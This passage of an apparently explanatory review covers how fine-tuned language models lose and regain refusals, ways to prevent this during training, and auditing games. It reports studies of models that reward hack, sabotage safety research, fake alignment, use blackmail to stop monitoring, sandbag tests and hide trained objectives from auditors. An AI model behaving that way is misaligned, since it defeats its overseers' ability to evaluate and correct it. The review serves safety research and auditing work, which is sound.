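| 4. Patch along the refusal direction | Strong repair | Partial repair | Almost no repair |

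The company should run the tests in this order and measure general ability alongside them. If the self-audit and the reflection prompt both fail but the model still solves mathematics problems, the damage is probably specific to safety. If the model fails at mathematics too, the company can learn little about the cause from the first two results.

The early tests can't always distinguish the causes. In Llama, RLVR and removing the refusal direction both left the self-audit results close to the original model's and made the model responsive to reflection. The retained contrast differs between the two, and comparing the weights with the original model's would directly reveal the edit that removed the refusal direction.

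These patterns come from six models, each with a single known cause. A contractor's model may have gone through several stages, or lost its refusals through harmless fine-tuning, which this experiment did not include. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which repair to try first than for proving what happened.

### Does each cause need its own repair?

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that uniform defences are unlikely to succeed against such different kinds of damage. This goes further than their results, which show that one patch and one prompt do not work equally well on all six models. They consider two families of defence insufficient against SFT and RLVR but tested neither. They also did not test an output filter, which works the same way whatever made the model unsafe.

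The larger problem is that the SFT models were badly damaged in general. A model whose mathematics score fell from 71.3% to 9.1% may be hard to repair because of that damage, not because it learned from harmful examples. To separate these explanations, one would have to repeat the tests on SFT models that are just as harmful but still capable.

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) produced such a model in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples with LoRA. Harmful answers rose from 2% to 88%, while average accuracy on three general tests fell by only 0.3 percentage points. However, these tests could miss the kind of damage at issue. On one of them, a set of elementary science questions, Qwen's score rose slightly after harmful SFT even though its mathematics performance collapsed.

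Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested the same Llama-3.1 model as Kabir and Tiganj on four measures of ability, including GSM8K. The model averaged 76.4 before harmful fine-tuning, 67.7 after LoRA and 77.5 after AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes the update unevenly across the weights. Harmful SFT can therefore remove a model's refusals without severely damaging its abilities, and the severe damage in the three-way comparison reflects how that training was done.

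Even SFT on harmless data can badly damage a model if it is aggressive enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen and Llama models on up to 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers. When they trained all of Llama's weights on the full set, its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%. With LoRA, it fell only to 65.3%.

Their work also shows that SFT does not always erase the model's refusal mechanism. After they trained a safety-tuned Llama on 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time, up from 0%. They then measured at each layer how strongly the model favoured refusal words and compliance words. The refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. This pattern resembles the RLVR row of the invented example more than the SFT row.

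Guo and colleagues argue that the change happens mainly in the last layer. When they replaced the last layer's activations with those of the safe model, they recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusal. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the last layer's output almost directly determines the next word. Copying that output from the safe model nearly guarantees the safe model's choice of word, wherever the fault arose. The layer-by-layer reading does not have this problem.

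An older experiment found large differences even between two models both trained with SFT. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, with ten examples each. One set paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other taught the model a new, obedient identity. Both models rose from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point harmfulness scale. In the model trained on harmful answers, activations for harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart in the middle layers but much less so in the upper ones. In the model given a new identity, they stayed as distinct as in the original model in every layer.

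"SFT" is therefore too broad a category for choosing a repair. The examples, the number of training steps and whether the training changed all the weights may matter as much as the objective. A record that gives only the method would be less useful to the company than the three-way comparison suggests.

Leong and colleagues also found that probes fitted to the original model's activations at layers 14 to 16 still recognised harmful requests accurately in both unsafe versions. This favours a uniform defence, because a company could use such a probe to block requests without knowing which kind of fine-tuning had taken place. The evidence covers one model and two kinds of SFT, so the company should first check the probe on its own model.

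### Realignment after harmful fine-tuning

Restoring one direction is a very small repair. Realignment, which trains an unsafe model to be safe again, can change many directions at once. Gong and colleagues compared two kinds on models that they had made harmful with SFT. The first was ordinary SFT on 1,000 instructions with safe responses. The second, which they call self-supervised representation defence (SSRD), uses 50 harmful requests and no responses. It trains the model to return to the original model's activations on those requests:

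$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i) - h_{\text{original}}(x_i) \rVert_1$$

Here $h$ is the last token's activations in the final layer, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

| Model and harmful training | Original | After harmful training | After SFT realignment | After SSRD |
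|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, all weights, 100 examples | 2% | 86% | 64% | 6% |
| Llama-2, LoRA, 100 examples | 2% | 86% | 66% | 26% |
| Llama-2, LoRA, 10 examples | 2% | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| Beaver, LoRA, 10 examples | 40% | 80% | 55% | 21% |
| Mistral, LoRA, 100 examples | 64% | 92% | 78% | 83% |

Models made harmful by SFT can be repaired. After SSRD, the Llama models' general accuracy was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points below the original model's, compared with 5.1 to 7.2 points after SFT realignment. The test had only 50 questions, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 90% to 0% is far too large to be due to chance.

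SSRD, like any method that copies the original model, is limited by how safe the original was. Mistral answered 64% of harmful requests before anyone attacked it, so restoring its original activations would not be expected to make it safe. A company whose parent model was already unsafe would need to do its own safety training or use a different parent.

SFT realignment probably did poorly because of its data more than its method, since the "safe" responses evidently did not teach Llama to refuse the test questions. Llama answered between 61% and 67% of harmful requests after realignment, whether it started at 10%, 42% or 90%. The team had fine-tuned the model that started at 10% only on mathematics, and realignment made it answer about six times as many harmful requests. It also reduced that model's score on GSM8K from 28.7% to 8.9%, whereas SSRD left it at 28.2%.

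SFT on other data can repair a model with very few examples. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with ten safety examples in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 in a model fine-tuned on 5,000. The company should try this early, because it needs neither the parent model nor the training record. As with any repair, the company must also count refusals of harmless requests.

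Another sign that the refusal mechanism had survived was that forcing the answer to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. By contrast, after the harmful fine-tuning in Leong and colleagues, the models often returned to harmful content even when the first 50 tokens were a refusal. Prefilling a refusal is therefore a quick extra test of how badly the refusal mechanism is damaged.

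The strongest evidence that a repair's success depends on the earlier training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who made Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2 harmful with six methods and then tried to realign them with the same six. DPO generally restored safety best, but it lost this advantage when LoRA or its compressed variant QLoRA had caused the harm. DPO also reduced Llama's general ability. One safety preference dataset worked better than another.

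Repair can harm a model that doesn't need it. Most of the attacks failed against Gemma, and realigning it afterwards with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made it less safe. A company should confirm that its model is unsafe before trying to fix it, and keep an untouched copy.

### Repair or a fresh start

If the company has the parent model and the contractor's data, it can also discard the faulty model and fine-tune the parent again without the harmful examples. For a LoRA update trained on a few thousand examples, retraining may take less work than diagnosing the fault.

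Starting over is clearly better when general ability has collapsed, because restoring refusals does not bring back lost skills. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of one Llama model on 5,000 harmless examples, its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 30.6%. The safety examples removed the harmful answers but raised MMLU by only about two points.

It is also better when the company suspects a fault that its tests may not reveal, since misalignment can survive retraining on harmless data and reappear in particular contexts. Repeated repair is a poor substitute, because each repair may work less well than the last. When Zhang and colleagues put Llama through five rounds of harmful training and realignment, slightly more harmful behaviour remained after each round, and general ability declined. If a first repair fails, the company should return to the saved copy and try another method from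 there.

Repair makes more sense when the contractor's data is missing or the fine-tuning was expensive, provided the model is otherwise capable. It is also the natural choice when someone has removed a refusal direction, because the company can undo that edit with the original weights.

Starting from a clean checkpoint does not guarantee a safe model, because fine-tuning on harmless data can remove refusals again. Guo and colleagues found that the Llama model that had lost most of its MMLU score kept a score of 64.5% when they used LoRA on the same 5,000 examples, but attacks still succeeded 58.8% of the time. The company should repeat the fine-tuning with LoRA, add a small set of safety examples at the end, and run the same safety tests it would run on a repaired model.

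## Preventing the problem during training

If the company starts over from a clean checkpoint, its contractor can also change how the model learns. Some protections must be applied during pretraining, which neither of them controls, so the company can get those only by choosing a parent model whose developer used them. All of these measures depend on predicting what could go wrong, because whoever does the training must decide what to prevent before anyone has seen the model misbehave.

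### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Safety training usually suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it, so an attacker can restore it with a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning such knowledge in the first place. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that excluded text related to biological weapons.

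Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document with fewer than two technical terms from a list, which is about 92% of the pretraining data. The second runs a small classifier on the rest and removes the documents it labels dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. As a precaution, the team removed every document with two or more of the listed terms from the main pretraining data. They used the classifier in only one version, for a shorter final phase of training.

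The resulting models did no better than chance on fill-in questions about the filtered subjects, and their scores on general tests did not noticeably fall. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents of the kind they had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the knowledge missing from filtered models.

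This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing time would not deter a serious attacker. The difficulty of gathering the documents might. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

An attacker who has such documents can also put them in the prompt. When given a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. Adding a circuit breaker, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful content, largely prevented this. The combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

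The developer has to identify the dangerous subject before pretraining starts. If another subject later proves dangerous, the developer can exclude it from the training data only by pretraining again, so in practice it would rely on circuit breakers and output filters. Removing too much data is easier to correct when the developer keeps the weights private, because the developer can give trusted users a database with the missing material.

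### Teaching safety during pretraining

Filtering works less well against bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing insults or trying to comply with a harmful request. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that it can even backfire. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. Each model then received the same chat and safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on mathematics.

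| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The rewritten texts keep the facts but explain why the subject is sensitive. For the worst material, the team instead generated conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses. They then turned these into the moral lessons, written like educational web pages. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text did poorly because its training data contained no harmful material, so it had not learned how to respond to such material.

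Before the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks almost never succeeded against any of the models. A company that tested two candidate parent models at that point would see no difference between them, so it should fine-tune a copy of each on its own data and test again.

The warning tag is a special token that the team inserted at random places in harmful passages. As the model writes an answer, a decoding method called SafeBeam drafts several continuations at once and, at each step, discards the half after which the model assigns the tag the highest probability. Teaching the model the tag only during fine-tuning left attack success at about 30%, so the model has to learn to associate the tag with harmful text early in training. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can use ordinary decoding, which ignores the tag.

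O'Brien and colleagues tested resistance to deliberate tampering by attacking versions of a model from this project with fine-tuning. These versions did not consistently resist better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that filtering removes knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to comply can emerge from almost any text. The evidence for safety pretraining therefore mostly concerns accidental damage, which is what the company has to worry about if it keeps the weights on its own servers.

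*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same recipe but varied when it began. The models trained on only the safest text until they switched to the full mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. With ordinary decoding, switching at 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models, and about 20% was best after mathematics fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, using the full mixture from the start was best on plain harmful requests, but switching later was still better against automated jailbreaks.

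Delay had little effect on the average score on seven ability benchmarks, which ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%. But accuracy on trivia questions fell from 12.7% with an immediate start to about 6% with a start at 60% or no start at all, presumably because the safest text leaves out many facts.

A later start also means less safety material in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues reply, fairly, that the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest, but they apparently pretrained only one model for each schedule. To use these results, a developer would have to predict how other people will run the model, which is little more than guesswork when the weights are open.

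### Choosing the fine-tuning objective

The contractor has no say in pretraining but does choose the fine-tuning objective. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They included SFT, DPO and ORPO. Another, conditional fine-tuning, marks examples with a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe". KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

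$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the new model gives every token the same probability as the original does, and it grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. The paper has a minus sign before the penalty, which is presumably a mistake, since it would reward divergence. The sixth objective was a form of inoculation prompting.

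The objectives hardly differed in safety after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens. At larger budgets, Vennemeyer and colleagues report that SFT and DPO made models much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the other objectives did. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the Llama model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of problems. The one trained with inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%, so the contractor would probably prefer it.

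The paper's own averages give a much weaker impression. These are the Llama results on mathematics across all five jailbreaks and all training budgets:

| Objective | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% |
| SFT | 8.5% |
| DPO | 9.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% |

SFT comes second, although the text describes it as consistently more vulnerable. On the other three tasks, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The claim that the objective becomes a primary driver of safety therefore rests on the longest runs and on particular jailbreaks. ORPO's training data also gave it an advantage, because the rejected responses included unsafe ones. DPO learned from these too but did not benefit as much, so they cannot fully explain ORPO's result.

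The team also asked the models questions that measure narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. At 400,000 tokens and more, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting increasingly gave answers associated with these traits. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change, although the KL penalty had the worst average result against jailbreaks.

A contractor choosing an objective needs to estimate how long training will run and judge which kind of fault matters most. If the run is short, ORPO may reduce accuracy for almost no gain in safety. For a few thousand customer-service examples, testing several checkpoints during an ordinary LoRA run is probably more useful than switching objectives in advance.

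### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes training data teaches a model a useful skill and a bad habit together. Suppose a contractor wants a model that writes in capital letters, but every response in the training set is also in Spanish. One example asks how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 and selling 5, and the response is "QUEDAN 7 PANES". Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model both to use capitals and to answer in Spanish.

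Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, such as "You always speak in Spanish," to the training prompt without changing the question or response, then removes it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used this instruction while training GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in capitalized Spanish. The model then answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

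Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has little reason to change the model's general habits. The SFT loss shows why this is plausible. If the model makes a choice with probability $p$, the loss for that choice is $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the choice's score $z$, the number from which the model computes the probability, is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

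so the push towards the choice has size $1-p$. The table treats language and capitals as separate choices and uses invented probabilities.

| Choice | Probability without the instruction | Push | Probability with the instruction | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Capitals | 1% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 |

With the instruction in place, the model still has to learn capitals but has almost nothing left to learn about Spanish.

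An experiment with made-up names supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on the association worked as an inoculation only after this training, because until then the name did not lead the model to expect the behaviour.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on strange but harmless tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misalignment in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. The same account explains why Betley and colleagues' model did not become misaligned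 when users explicitly asked for insecure code.

### When the inoculation prompt is wrong

The prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. In training on insecure code, a similarly worded prompt that never mentioned the flaws gave no protection. In another test, half the training examples contained a trigger followed by insecure code, and the other half contained secure code. Telling the model that it was evil did little, but telling it that it was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token worked well, even though the instruction didn't name the token.

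This is a concern for the company, because its training data is probably harmless apart from a few bad examples. A general instruction to misbehave, if added to all the data, would misdescribe most of the responses. If the contractor can identify the bad examples, it should usually delete them. Inoculation is more useful when the examples that teach the bad habit also teach something valuable.

Vennemeyer and colleagues may have run into this kind of mismatch. They added requests for faults such as logical fallacies to half their training prompts but apparently left the correct answers unchanged. A model trained this way may learn to ignore requests to misbehave. That would explain why their model resisted some jailbreaks better but changed as much in personality as the SFT model.

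A broad prompt would be convenient because developers rarely know exactly what a model will learn. However, Jose (2026) found in *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?* that simple prompts that work in small artificial experiments do not work in more complicated ones. If a prompt has to describe the behaviour more precisely, the developer has to foresee more of what the model will learn.

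Some of the measured benefit may also not be real. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that a model can tie everything it learned to the training prompt, so that removing the prompt weakens wanted and unwanted traits alike. Varying the prompt's wording during training brought back the useful trait, but also some of the unwanted one. GPT-4.1 possibly showed the same effect, since inoculating it against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capitals. This effect does not seem to explain all of the benefit, because training on insecure code with the similarly worded prompt did not help. Even so, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts.

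### Inoculating against reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may write a program that exits before the tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models became broadly misaligned when they learned such tricks in reinforcement learning. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to be aligned.

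*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports three remedies that worked: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. For inoculation prompting, the team told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. Describing the hacks as more misaligned increased misalignment, although Jose could not reproduce this with SFT. A developer who forbids hacking in the prompt while still rewarding it may therefore make misalignment worse.

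Inoculation can also target the hacking itself. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training prompt that tells the model to hard-code the solution to pass the tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training task when the prompt encouraged it, but almost never did once the researchers removed the encouragement.

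Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing Anthropic's result. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open-weight models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming problems. The models readily learned to hack but became broadly misaligned only inconsistently, and inoculation did not measurably help. Models trained with the prompt that asked for hacking had the highest average misalignment.

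This is a weak test of inoculation because there was little misalignment to prevent. Even the most misaligned models that received hints about the hacks averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% misalignment across the tests, and the margins of error were wide. The results do show that a developer cannot assume reward hacking leads to broad misalignment, or that one sentence will stop it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) succeeded with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny built 103 programming tasks with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, and hinted at how to cheat. They then measured misalignment with three sets of evaluations, one of which gave the model an opportunity to frame a colleague for breaking securities law. Without inoculation, models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned. When the training prompt described hacking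 as acceptable, the models hacked just as much but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

The two replications used different models, tasks and prompts, so nobody can say which difference mattered. The successful replication is better evidence about inoculation because its uninoculated models did become misaligned in repeated runs. But it tested only one model and one set of tasks, so we still don't know how often the method works.

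### Teaching the message in advance

An inoculation prompt only helps someone who controls the later training. The company might want a parent model that stays safe however a contractor fine-tunes it. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on synthetic documents could produce such a model. They generated about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They trained the model on these and an equal amount of ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt.

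By the usual tests, the documents had worked. The model defended their message in debates, applied it to related questions, and judged its own hacks more favourably. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents.

With four runs in one group and five in the other, chance alone would separate the groups completely less than 1% of the time. The documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement learning began, mainly in a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

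Documents can influence later learning in other cases. The same researchers wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. A model trained on them gave noticeably more consequentialist answers after it learned to reward hack, whereas neither the documents nor the hacking alone had much effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and being a bad assistant.

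That explanation fits the results but has not been thoroughly tested. The two sets of documents differed in subject and size as well as in whether an association already existed, and a much larger or more specific collection might have worked. O'Brien and colleagues also had disappointing results with documents containing false biology, which protected no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the dangerous questions.

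A developer who relies on synthetic documents has to predict how a belief will affect future training. Asking the model what it believes is a poor check, because here the answers were reassuring but the outcome was worse than doing nothing. The developer should instead run a small version of the expected training and measure the result.

### The same vector during or after training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These vectors allow a direct comparison between preventing a trait and suppressing it later. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects responses that show it and responses that don't. The vector $v$ is then a difference of averages, like the refusal direction.

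To suppress the trait after training, the operator subtracts the vector whenever the model runs. To prevent it, the developer does something that looks backwards and adds the vector during fine-tuning:

$$\text{after training: } h' = h - \alpha v \qquad \text{during training: } h' = h + \alpha v$$

The reasoning is similar to that of inoculation. Suppose the original model scores 2 for a trait and the training data favours a score of 6. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 6. If the vector adds the missing 4 during training, the weights don't need to change for that trait, and the score returns to 2 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector adds only 3, training changes the weights to add the remaining 1.

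Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two approaches while teaching 1,000 new facts to Qwen2.5-7B. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more, so they used a hallucination vector and chose the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

| Version | Strength | Accuracy on new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
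| Before fine-tuning | none | about 6% | original level |
| Vector subtracted after training | 2.0 | 37% | much lower |
| Vector added during training | 1.25 | 79% | largely unchanged |

Without either kind of steering, the fine-tuned model got 93% of the new facts right but hallucinated more. Steering during training to prevent hallucination reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, and steering afterwards to suppress it reduced accuracy by 56. The comparison is unusually fair because both steered versions hallucinated about the same amount, but it covers only one model and one trait.

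The developer has to know which trait to prevent, but taking the precaution when it isn't needed seems to do little harm to general ability. When Chen and Arditi fine-tuned the model on sound medical answers while applying vectors for evil, sycophancy or hallucination, MMLU scores barely changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below their starting levels.

But MMLU does not measure refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector at strengths up to 3. General knowledge and coherence stayed nearly constant. The next table shows how often the models expressed the trait at the highest strength and how the success rate of harmful requests changed on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

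| Model | Trait | Trait expressed at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

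Without the vector, the fine-tuned models expressed the traits 89% to 100% of the time, so prevention was only partial. One likely reason is that the researchers steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. The audit also tested subtracting the vector, but only from the original models, which had never learned the traits, so its results for the two approaches are not comparable.

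The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have removed many of the models' refusals, and the vector may have prevented some of that loss, though nobody chose it for that purpose. The experiment did not include a random vector of the same size, which would have shown whether the content of the vector mattered.

The sycophancy vector's effect depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another collection, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. These results come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. A contractor who uses a persona vector should still repeat the full set of refusal tests afterwards, with more than one collection of harmful requests, even if the trait is gone and the model is as capable as before.

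## Auditing with and without the training record

The contractor has delivered a retrained model that refuses harmful requests and answers customers well. The company wants an auditor to check whether anything else is wrong with it, and must decide how much of the training record to demand from the contractor. The best evidence on how much the record helps an auditor comes from auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

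### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which predict human judgements in RLHF. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three found the objective.

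The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to make the model give itself away. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers.

This result supports giving auditors more access, but it is only weak evidence about the training data in particular, because the losing team also lacked the weights. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

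Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to finding the objective.

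That is better evidence for the value of data, although Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game. The data was also unusually revealing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* using the original training documents, which explicitly describe 52 reward-model biases, so an auditor who finds them has most of the answer. The contractor's data probably contains no document that describes the fault.

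### Deliberate underperformance

A model that performs below its real ability in tests is sandbagging, which can lead a developer to underestimate what the model could do if misused. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular string or format. The other three were honest, but two had distracting habits, such as using many double negatives. The auditors could compare all five with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model they knew to be honest. They could not see the training data and were not allowed to work out which public model each of the five came from.

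In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so its wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model.

In the second phase, the auditors had up to 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one honest model but became less sure about Oak, so they ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The same method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where it was sandbagging, but they ran out of time to try it there.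 A higher score after this training is not conclusive evidence of sandbagging, because the method also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points.

The ban on identifying parent models probably mattered a great deal. Cedar and Oak both came from Llama-3.3-70B. If the auditors had known this, they could have run the parent on the same tests and seen that Cedar scored far lower. They were also 95% sure that Yew, an honest model, was sandbagging. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that do nothing. The auditors had access to Llama-3.1-8B, and comparing its weights with Yew's would have cleared Yew.

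The rule made sense for a game that simulated an outside evaluator with an unknown model. But nobody played the game without the rule, so the benefit of knowing the parent models is an inference. A score below the parent's does not prove sandbagging, since ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce ability. Such fine-tuning had lowered the scores of two of the honest models by about ten points on a security test, so the game's designers had to leave that test out for them.

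Auditing is easier when nobody has trained the model to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### AuditBench

An auditing game with only a handful of models can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test tools on 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and implanted each in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT on evasive answers or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a stronger method that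 also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
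| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat formatting. This can bring out material that the model has learned to withhold as an assistant. The helper made a large difference because the agent used the plain tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

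Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the gentler training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with KTO. On this last group, the hardest to audit, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

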